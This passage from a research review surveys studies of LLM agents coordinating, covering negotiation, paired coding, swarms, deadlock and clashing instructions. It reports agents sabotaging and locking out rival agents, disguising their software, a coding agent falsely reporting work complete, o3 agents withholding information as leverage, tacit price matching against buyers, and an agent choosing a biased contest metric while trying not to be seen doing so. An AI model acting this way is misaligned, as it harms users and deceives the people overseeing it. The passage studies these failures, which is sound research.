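The evidence for tools that help agents keep agreements is indirect but fairly good, because agents abandoned agreements whether or not they knew each other's projects. A simple tool could compare each purchase with the last agreed split before accepting it. In the group food orders, a check built into the platform worked better than asking agents to behave well, and the same may be true here.

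The evidence for longer memory is mixed. Wiping one agent's memory reduced the share of rounds with the best plan by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen pairs and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini pairs, but Sonnet pairs did slightly better without the memory. Memory can also lead agents to repeat a plan they could improve. Qwen pairs with compatible goals did this in 31 of 51 cases with their memories intact, but in only 5 of 24 when one agent had forgotten the plan. A record of past deals would need to show what the agents missed as well as what they agreed on.

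*PieArena* (2026) tested a related aid in negotiation exercises from business-school courses. One part tracks what the other side seems to want, and another sets goals for each round. The aid helped weaker models a lot and the strongest ones much less. Aids that improve the results of Qwen 3.5 Flash may therefore add little to a more capable model.

### Does the game predict how deployed agents behave?

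An obvious reason for doubt is that none of the three models in the main experiment was a flagship, and all are now well behind the best available. In a follow-up, pairs of Qwen 3.6 Plus agents reached the best plan in 79.2% of rounds with compatible goals, compared with 43.8% for pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between companies in a supply chain, likewise finds that more capable models achieve more of the possible gains and accept fewer deals that leave them worse off.

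Performance also depends on which models are paired. Under strong conflict, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together achieved 79.8% of the best total, while two copies of Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.7% and two copies of GPT-5 mini achieved 68.2%. A company that tests its agent only against copies of that agent could badly misjudge how well it would work with other people's agents.

The format of a negotiation can change results more than the choice of model. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 closed 4% of deals when they knew only the overall time limit and 32% when they were also reminded of the time left. When the limit was a number of turns, the same models closed at least 95%. The stone game is measured in messages rather than minutes, so it could miss failures that would be common between agents with a time limit.

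The penalty for clashing is also unusual. Overspending on the shared compute cluster could likewise leave everybody with nothing, but two agents that claim the same calendar slot usually lose one meeting, not the whole day. If the penalty were milder, an agent could sometimes gain by taking more than its agreed share, and messages about intentions would be harder to believe. Real agents may also represent more than two users, whose power may be unequal and who may not assign exact points to each outcome.

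The kinds of mistakes are more likely to carry over to other tasks than their rates are. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes similar failures in pairs of agents working on spatial and logic puzzles: agents don't ask a needed question, commit before they have combined their information, or treat a proposal as confirmed when the partner hasn't checked it. The paper illustrates these failures with individual cases, so it doesn't show how common they are. Because they occurred in tasks with no stone to divide, the rules of one negotiation game are less likely to be the cause.

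## Agents whose work depends on each other

Two agents writing code for the same program can both finish everything their users asked for, and they have no fixed resource to divide. But the program works only if their changes fit together. The agents' goals are compatible, so a conflict of interest can't explain their failures.

### Two features in one codebase

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. They built pools of features by starting from real changes to each library and adding features that a team might plausibly want at the same time. Every pair of features in a pool makes one task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. For each pool they also wrote one combined solution that passes every feature's tests, which shows that the features are compatible. However, the separate reference solutions for the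 two features conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message arrives at the recipient's next step, but neither can see the other's files. When both have finished, an evaluation program combines their changes. It first tries a standard merge in Git, a version-control tool, which reports a conflict if both agents changed the same block of lines. If that doesn't produce working code, the program tries keeping both agents' lines, and then has a small language model clean up trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the combined code passes the tests for both features.

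The baseline is one agent that implements both features. It has the same total work to do, but it knows both descriptions and sees every edit, so it never has to ask or guess what a partner is doing. The difference between its result and the partnered agents' result therefore measures how much splitting the work hurts performance.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
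|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues round the success of the GPT-5 and Claude pairs to 25%. Over all five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs 558, so splitting the work cost 46% of the successes. (The paper's abstract gives a lower average loss of 30%.)

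Pairs fell furthest behind single agents on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have enough effort left for coordination on easy tasks, but can't manage both the work and the coordination on harder ones. The narrow gap on hard tasks is weak evidence, because the researchers rated a task as hard if single agents failed it, and pairs can't do much worse than agents that almost never succeed. The narrow gap on easy tasks is better evidence, because pairs could have done much worse than single agents on those.

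Poor programming alone doesn't explain the pairs' failures. In a later version of the paper, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks in which each agent could implement its own feature alone. Pairs of the best models still failed about half of them. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks while agents solved only three out of ten, so dividing the work doesn't have to cause so many failures.

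On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. But if features failed independently, the two-agent result would imply success rates of about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the extra agents seem to have made coordination harder as well.

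### Why messages reduced conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the message channel. With only the ordinary Git merge, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 13.9% to 20.4% and of Claude pairs from 12.3% to 16.7%. After the two more forgiving merge steps, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with messages (25.9%) than without them (27.3%).

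So the evaluation program could have repaired most of the conflicts that messages prevented. A team without such repairs would have gained something from talking. The remaining failures came largely from changes that merged but didn't work together. Messages had no visible effect on those failures, although some agents used as much as a fifth of their actions for messaging.

A transcript from the Jinja template library illustrates the difference. Two agents each had to add an option to a filter that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1's option, `case_sensitive`, decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and it should be off by default to match an existing filter. Agent 2's option, `reverse`, puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the filter function's signature, which lists what the function accepts, so separate edits there would clash.

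The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. Agent 1 said it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and described where Agent 2 should insert its option. Agent 2 replied that it would wait for Agent 1 to finish. Waiting couldn't help, because Agent 1's finished code would never appear in Agent 2's copy. To avoid a clash, Agent 2 then put both options into its own version and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Agent 1 didn't notice the mistake, and the task failed.

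Khatua and colleagues point out that one message giving the exact default would have prevented this. The agents had agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do, so their joint plan was incomplete. Negotiating agents also struggle to form joint plans. The researchers may have contributed to the problem by telling agents to prevent merge conflicts and to coordinate "line-by-line", with exact file paths and line numbers, while putting much less emphasis on agreeing how the code should behave. They found that improving the wording of the instructions helped only marginally, but the changes they describe were also mostly aimed at merge conflicts.

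### Broken expectations, broken promises and a clean split

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 26%, as in the Jinja transcript, the agents failed to exchange something they needed to know. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code. Access to a shared version history might have exposed the missing check, though the later version of the paper lists trouble with version-control tools as a separate cause of failure.

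The largest group, 42%, is failures of expectation, in which an agent receives its partner's plan but acts as if it hadn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a certain section header together with the first agent's code, because that would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. Its copy omitted a pair of curly braces the first agent had specified, and the merge kept the faulty copy. More messages would hardly have helped, since the partner had already received a clear warning.

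Some pairs did divide their work well. In one task from Click, a library for command-line programs, both features affected the function that opens a text editor. One agent read the code to see how the function reaches the editor. It then proposed that it add support for editing several files while its partner isolated the editor's environment. It also asked the partner not to change the underlying editor code. The partner agreed and named the layer where it would work instead.

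After this exchange, each agent knew what the other would leave alone, and neither had to predict the details of the other's work. Another pair split a file by line number, with one agent editing lines 68 to 84 and the other inserting new code after line 84.

The Jinja options were harder to separate because they share a function signature. But the rules let agents redistribute the features, so one agent could have taken over the whole function. A pair working on a different library did something similar with a shared file. One agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work, each naming who would edit that file, and its partner picked one. Khatua and colleagues found that such agreements were rare and occurred mostly in successful runs.

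Pairs of newer models achieve more than pairs of older ones, but not necessarily more than a single agent. *Relic* (2026) reports a comparison on 47 of the tasks using Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair solved 13, again a loss of half. A pair using Relic, a system that organizes agents as peers without a permanent lead, solved 28. Relic's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the two-task advantage over a single agent could easily be chance. But the increase from 13 to 28 suggests that better organization can remove most of the loss. On the 469 tasks left in the full benchmark after the developers excluded broken ones, Relic pairs solved 79.1%, compared with 74.4% for the best earlier system with a lead and 59.1% for the best earlier pair of peers.

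### Swarms that build a game

In CooperBench, the researchers decide which features overlap, but on a longer project agents can choose how much to depend on each other. Anthropic observed this by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy web game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. Some swarms had instructions only to form teams and work together, some received a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive. These differences had little effect.

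The model made a large difference. Anthropic measured what fraction of pull requests the swarm merged and how much code the agents shared. An agent's code sharing for one file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is the average across its files, weighted by the proportion of each file it wrote itself. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another. Its sharing is 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23. An agent whose files contain no other agent's code scores 0.

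Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but these often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms merged most of their pull requests, largely because their agents worked separately, with the typical agent writing nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 swarms merged a high fraction while also sharing a fair amount of code by comparison, though still little in absolute terms.

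Working separately can be faster than sharing code when merges often fail. Suppose two agents each need a component that finds paths across the game's map, and writing one takes four hours. If one agent writes it for both, and each spends an hour fitting it to its own code, the total is six hours instead of eight. But if the shared version fails to merge, the second agent has to write its own, and the total rises to ten. Sharing therefore saves time on average only if the merge succeeds in more than half of cases. With the merge rates of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents would probably have done better to work separately.

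Keeping agents' work in separate files prevents conflicts, but it also keeps the agents from combining what they know. Two path-finding components may treat the same wall differently, and a correction to one never reaches the other. Some parts of a game are also of little use alone. An agent building a weapon shop needs to know how much damage the weapons do, which depends on how another agent has designed the fights. If no agent will rely on another's code, each has to write a simplified copy of everything it needs, an inefficiency similar to the hold-up problem in economics.

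The two measures don't show whether working together made a better game. Every swarm's game was poor, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve, and none ran at human speed. Sonnet 5 agents were better at combining their changes, but there is no evidence that players would have noticed the difference.

### A search that needs little coordination

Swarms have an easier job when one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. Missing one flaw in such a search doesn't invalidate the others found, whereas one wrong default in a program can make the whole program fail its tests.

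With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (3.2 per million). However, about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were limited to. Without those flaws, the swarm's rate drops to roughly 4.9 per million, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis.

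The two lists had only 12 flaws in common, so the independent agents found nine that the swarm had missed despite its much larger budget. When findings can be combined like this, it is worth running both methods even if neither is clearly better. The model again mattered more than the arrangement, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

### Free help that agents withhold

Programmers who rely on each other need compatible code, but they also need answers to their questions, which colleagues can usually give without losing anything. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents give this kind of help when they lose nothing by it and their instructions call for it.

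Ten agents running on the same model play 20 rounds. Each starts with a different part of a set of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. The agent that submits a task receives the revenue from it, but every agent is told to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

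An agent gains nothing by withholding a piece, so this is not a social dilemma. The best policy is to request every missing piece, send every piece that others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. One cycle takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy finished 204.

Agents may finish fewer tasks because they are unwilling to share, or because they are unable to ask for the right pieces and submit on time. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, a program sent all the necessary requests and the agents chose how to respond, so a poor result would suggest that they were unwilling to share. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully and the agents chose what to request and when to submit, so a poor result would suggest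 that they lacked the ability.

The table shows what percentage of the program's 204 tasks were finished. The last two columns show remedies, which the researchers tested without any automation.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Explicit procedure | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
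| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. Its agents could request and submit almost perfectly when a program gave the answers, but they reached only 15% when they decided the answers themselves. In 39.3% of the entries recording their reasoning, o3 agents wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, shared readily but seldom collected what they needed.

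The test separates the two causes less cleanly than Yadav and colleagues suggest. With o3-mini, automating the requests cut the result from 50% to 17%. Unwillingness alone shouldn't make agents do worse when a program makes their requests for them. Without automation, o3-mini agents answered about 95% of requests, and their reasoning almost never mentioned withholding. Perhaps the constant stream of automatic requests overwhelmed them. Even o3 had problems besides withholding, since its agents submitted only 45% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces.

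One remedy, an explicit procedure, spelled out the best policy in three steps. The other, a bonus, paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it shared, only a tenth of what a finished task earned. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, while the procedure raised it to 63, as one would expect if o3 agents were able to help but not inclined to. GPT-5-mini also did badly when it only had to respond to requests, yet it gained more from the procedure than from the bonus. Since the procedure includes an instruction to send what others request, it may correct a misunderstanding about sharing as well as a lack of skill. Neither remedy made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, which were already sharing.

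A third remedy hid from each agent the other agents' revenues, the public messages and its own notes from earlier rounds. With o3-mini, this raised the result from 50% to 65%, more than either other remedy did. With Claude Sonnet 4, the result fell from 65% to 55%, though with five runs per condition that fall could be chance. Hiding this information may help agents that treat a shared task as a contest, but it is a disadvantage for agents that use it to follow the group's progress.

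The paper's title overstates its evidence about capability. Performance was almost unrelated to a model's general capability, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate positive or negative relationship. All eight date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The results show that agents told to cooperate may still withhold help they could give at no loss to themselves, but not how often current agents would do so.

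When the group grew to 20 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's result fell from 79% to 73% of what the program achieved. The paper reports a much larger drop in the share of ready tasks that agents finished, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 99.8% to 73.2%. But its figures for 20 agents match the number of finished tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure.

### When a team does better than one agent

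A company that controls all the agents can avoid these problems by using only one. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines when that is the better choice. The study compared 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five ways of organizing agents and three model families. It kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

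The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did on the same work. Above a certain level of solo performance, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 94% of the configurations tested on two benchmarks of software and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a general law. Their fuller statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is much better at picking an arrangement than at predicting the exact score.

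Simple arithmetic explains such a threshold. Suppose a team solves 30% of the tasks that a single agent would fail, but fails 20% of the tasks that the single agent would solve. If the single agent solves 40% of tasks, the team gains 18 percentage points and loses 8, reaching 50%. If the single agent solves 80%, the team gains 6 points and loses 16, falling to 70%. The gains and losses are equal when the single agent solves 60%, and above that rate the team does worse. The threshold is higher for a team that fails fewer of the tasks a single agent would solve, so whether to use a team depends on how well the agents coordinate as well as on how good each one is.

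*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found similar results. It divided each task among a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that writes the code and a verifier that approves the result. Access controls kept each agent to its role. With Gemini 3 Flash, teams scored 15.7 points higher than a single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and 8.8 points higher on the next fifth. On the remaining tasks, teams scored 6.8 to 10.1 points lower. The average difference across all tasks was close to zero.

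Sorting tasks by their solo scores exaggerates this pattern, because some tasks land in the lowest group by bad luck and would have gone better on any second attempt. This problem affects the comparison between models less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20 percentage points more tasks as a team than alone, while the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 35.6% to 37.8%.

Verifiers were unreliable as a final check. When they gave a verdict on work that failed the tests, they approved it 49% of the time, and teams running on Gemini 3 Flash scored 5.5 points higher without a verifier. Executors also seem to have left much of the planners' information unused. On a sample of tasks, the planners' messages included 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the executors wrote or read through their tools. Executors can use information without repeating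 its exact terms, so the true loss is probably smaller.

A team may not help even when a single agent scores poorly. Working alone, GPT-5 failed more than half of the CooperBench tasks, and pairs of GPT-5 agents failed even more. Each agent in a pair took half of the work, and neither was assigned to plan the whole or check that the halves fitted together.

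## Agents that claim the same resource at once or hold incompatible instructions

Agents that depend on each other can also deadlock, which means that each is stuck waiting for something the other holds. Suppose one agent has reserved a test runner and needs the staging database to finish its job, while another has reserved the database and needs the runner. Neither can finish unless one of them gives something up. Neither agent has done anything obviously wrong, because reserving one resource and then waiting for the next is usually sensible.

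The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, from computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits forever for the fork on their right.

Picking up the forks in a fixed order prevents this deadlock. The forks are numbered from 1 to 5, and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. In a deadlock, each philosopher would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one held by a neighbor. The numbers would then have to keep rising around the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible.

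### Deadlock among language models

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) turned the problem into a test for language models called DPBench. At each step, an agent can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats and then puts them back automatically. The standard instructions tell the agents to avoid deadlock, maximize the number of meals, and share them fairly. The researchers varied the number of agents (five or ten), whether they act simultaneously or in turn, and how often they exchange messages.

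These are the deadlock rates for five agents without messages:

| Agents | Acting simultaneously | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Program choosing at random | 13% | 0% |

When the agents acted simultaneously, all five language models deadlocked more often than a program that chose its actions at random. Four of them did much worse than the program. GPT-5.2's higher deadlock rate could be chance, since each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, and its agents ate more meals than the random ones.

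Taking turns solved the problem for most models, because each agent can see what the previous ones have done. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 failed while taking turns, the cause was different. DPBench counts any long period without progress as a deadlock, and in the stuck Claude runs the agents spent more than a third of their actions waiting. No agent in those runs ever held two forks or put one down.

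The researchers then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often:

| Change | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbors will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
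| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages probably fails because the agents write their messages at the same time too. Five agents can all announce that they are about to take the left fork, and they have to act as soon as they've read each other's plans. With more rounds they can change their plans in response, though three rounds take four to five times as many calls to the model. Letting the agents remember earlier steps made no detectable difference.

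The instruction to predict the neighbors' actions also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab, so its success doesn't show that prediction alone is enough. Each of these changes had only 20 runs, except the single round of messages, which had 30. Even no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%.

Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten agents at the table, the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. A deadlock occurs only when every agent holds exactly one fork. Agents that always made the same choice would deadlock in a group of any size, but if their choices vary at all, a deadlock is less likely in a larger group. If each agent tossed a coin to choose a side, all five would choose the same side 6% of the time, compared with 0.2% of the time for all ten.

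### Why identical agents get in each other's way

Suppose two agents want a resource that only one can use at a time. In each round, each agent either tries for it or holds back, and an agent succeeds only if it tries alone. If each tries with an independent probability of 1/2, exactly one tries in half of all rounds, so they need two rounds on average before one succeeds. If both always make the same choice, neither ever succeeds. If they make the same choice in 80% of rounds and choose independently in the rest, exactly one tries in only 10% of rounds, and the average wait rises to ten rounds.

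Copies of one language model tend to choose alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time and people 3.5%.

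The models usually understood the task. Their written reasoning mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but two copies looking for an obscure answer can choose the same one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced matching in every condition, so it helped when the copies had to differ but hurt when they had to match. Even at extreme temperature settings, the models remained worse than people at giving different answers.

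Games show a similar split. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. Several small open-weight models did well when both players gained by choosing the same action, but came close to the worst possible result when both gained by choosing different ones. The two commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both kinds of game. It isn't clear how their copies chose different actions. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2 and may have used those numbers, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe the players as having no index that could break a tie.

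Labels help only if agents can work out what the labels mean for the task. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model eight targets to collect in ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, an agent gets a target only if the other agent chooses a different one. In another, both have to choose the same target at once. In the first version, agents that choose among eight targets with the same probabilities will pick the same target at least one time in eight. Their chance of collecting all eight in the minimum of four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%, whatever the model or temperature.

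Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower didn't solve this, since the names don't determine which targets belong to whom. The researchers then compared different ways for the agents to reason, with these success rates:

| What the agents reason about | Targets to divide | Targets to collect together |
|---|---|---|
| The scene, without a model of the partner | 41% | 97% |
| What the partner will do next | 73% | 87% |
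| What each target requires, and which part falls to each role | 99% | 100% |

An agent that predicts what its copy will do mostly relies on its own reasoning. When the targets had to go to different agents, these predictions were right only about 30% of the time. The third method works because both copies work out the same division of labor and their roles assign them different parts of it, so reasoning alike helps them. Yuan and colleagues designed both the method and this test, but their method also had the best average results on two established benchmarks.

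The same problem appeared in Anthropic's swarms. In an early version of the experiment where agents built a fantasy game, 30 agents running on one model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". Adding each agent's identifier to the name would have prevented that clash. In another test, agents could choose any impressive project and talk to each other, but more than half still built either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

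Agents that act alike can also harm people outside their group. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. The agents had no direct way to communicate, but they matched each other's prices to the cent through a public listings board. Because they responded to the listings in the same way, buyers lost the protection that competition between sellers normally provides.

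Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies of the same model. But agents from one company that start at the same hour with the same instructions would have much the same problem as the swarm.

### Random delays, fixed orders and arbiters

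Early Ethernet dealt with a version of this problem among computers that shared a network cable. When two transmissions collided, each computer stopped, waited for a random time and tried again. If two agents each pick one of two time slots at random, they clash again half of the time. With eight slots, they clash one time in eight. A common rule is therefore to double the range of possible delays after every failure, so that agents that keep colliding spread their attempts further apart.

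Random delays require neither a leader nor agreement on which agent has priority. But they waste time, as the low number of meals in DPBench suggests, and they work only if they differ between agents. Agents should get them from a random number generator, because two copies of a model that try to make up a random number may well produce the same one.

By contrast, the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment soon began sending requests automatically, 30 times a second. They shared a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. If an agent had doubled its waiting time after each rejection, starting at a thirtieth of a second, it would have sent 11 requests in the first 34 seconds instead of more than 1,000.

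However, if only one agent slows down, it leaves more capacity for the others. The job queue is also a social dilemma, and giving each agent good advice may not be enough. The queue's operator could remove the incentive not to slow down by making agents that send too many requests wait longer.

A fixed order wastes less time. In DPBench's version, even-numbered philosophers start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. This produced more meals than any other remedy but distributed them least evenly, because the same philosophers had the advantage in every round. Agents that meet repeatedly could rotate the order. But all of them must know and follow it, and an inactive agent at the front can hold up the agents behind it.

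Agents without numbers can use randomness to put themselves in order. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent broadcasts a random string of bits, and all of them sort the strings by a rule they already share. With 20-bit strings, the chance that any two of ten agents draw the same one is about 1 in 23,000. One exchange of messages is enough here, although it wasn't in DPBench, because the agents' strings are almost certain to differ.

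An arbiter is a program or agent that decides who may use a resource. It can grant two resources together or not at all, so that no agent holds one while waiting for the other. Even a simple arbiter that lets only four of the five philosophers sit down at once prevents deadlock, because with five forks at least one of the four can always get a second. The arbiter needs authority over the resource, and if the arbiter fails, all the agents have to wait. It also needs to be told whose work is urgent, for example through a stated priority order like the one used for the release queue.

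In most clashes over a branch name or a time slot, users don't care which of these methods the agents use, because every user gets what they asked for, though some get it a little later.

### One program and three target languages

Sometimes users ask for incompatible results, so no order of access can satisfy them all. Anthropic tested this with three agents running on the same model. Each was told to rewrite the same Python web backend in a different language (Rust, Go and TypeScript in the episodes Anthropic describes). At the start, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each had its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change.

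Anthropic based the scenario on behavior it had seen in real use. It ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting four hours, and sorted them by outcome:

- **Force:** an agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one refuse to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the conflict is still going on at the end.

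Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, while most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Agents running on every model sabotaged each other before any settlement. They shut down each other's programs, took away each other's access and disguised their own software so the others wouldn't recognize and remove it. Some of the sabotage continued automatically after an agent started it.

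The agents escalated because they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Suppose the Rust agent installs its version of the program. The TypeScript agent finds its own version gone, restores it and adds a script to keep it running. The Rust agent now sees its work disappear every few minutes, thinks it is being attacked and blocks whoever is responsible. The TypeScript agent takes the block as confirmation that somebody is hostile. Each agent considers its own steps defensive, even though they give the other a reason to escalate further.

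The same evidence would also fit a second agent following an order from its own user. Locking out an intruder makes sense, but if the other agent is a colleague with a conflicting order, the right response is to ask what that order is. One exchange of messages could settle whether the other agent is hostile, whereas adding security measures only makes hostility look more likely.

### How the truces came about

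In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents concluded that the conflict came from their instructions. They wrote notes in the shared code or in separate files, apologized, removed their harmful software, explained their instructions, and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly while the others had acted with integrity.

The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended, so it is a poor measure of the harm done along the way. In some Mythos episodes, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and agreed on a truce. Mythos agents were often good at locking others out, so their greater skill also made force quicker. If the program had been serving real customers, an outage in the first hour would have mattered even if the agents had settled the conflict in the second.

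Anthropic suspects that successful agents think more about how others see the situation and will react. It also considers how an agent that can work unsupervised should judge when to stop and ask to be an open question. The experiment can't show how much either factor contributes, because the models differ in many other ways. A useful comparison would be to tell the agents at the start that others have conflicting orders. If Opus 4.6 agents then stopped fighting, their main problem would be failing to work this out for themselves.

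Identical agents may also find it easier to make peace. When a Mythos 5 agent offers a truce, the other two are likely to find the offer reasonable because they run on the same model. It might fare worse against an Opus 4.6 agent, which could use the pause to secure the machine. The experiment had no groups that mixed models, so the 98% may be too high for conflicts between agents from different companies.

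### Tournaments the agents invented

Agents that agree to a truce still have to choose the program's language. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents chose by holding a tournament that compared the program's performance in each language. Rust won one of these tournaments, and the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the Rust code and gave up on their users' instructions.

The losers conceded although nothing forced them to. The episodes don't establish why, but they may have conceded because more fighting would have left their users worse off. Suppose each user values a working program in their chosen language at 10, a working program in another language at 4, and an endless conflict at 0. If Rust has an 80% chance of winning and the other two languages have 10% each, entering the tournament is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to each of the other users. After losing, a user still has 4, which is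 more than renewed fighting would bring. The agents had also agreed on a criterion that all of them could check, so a loser had no good grounds for disputing the result.

By the same figures, agents should accept even a contest that heavily favors someone else, which gives whoever proposes the rules a lot of power. The Rust agent used that power by looking for a measure that would seem neutral and that Rust would probably win, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Performance is a reasonable measure, and Rust programs are typically fast. But the TypeScript user may have chosen that language because the rest of the team can maintain it, which a speed test doesn't measure.

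The agents could have made the contest fairer by each proposing one measure and counting all three, or by having someone with no stake in the outcome choose. Neither change would have addressed the larger objection that the users hadn't agreed to a contest at all.

### When to return a conflict to people

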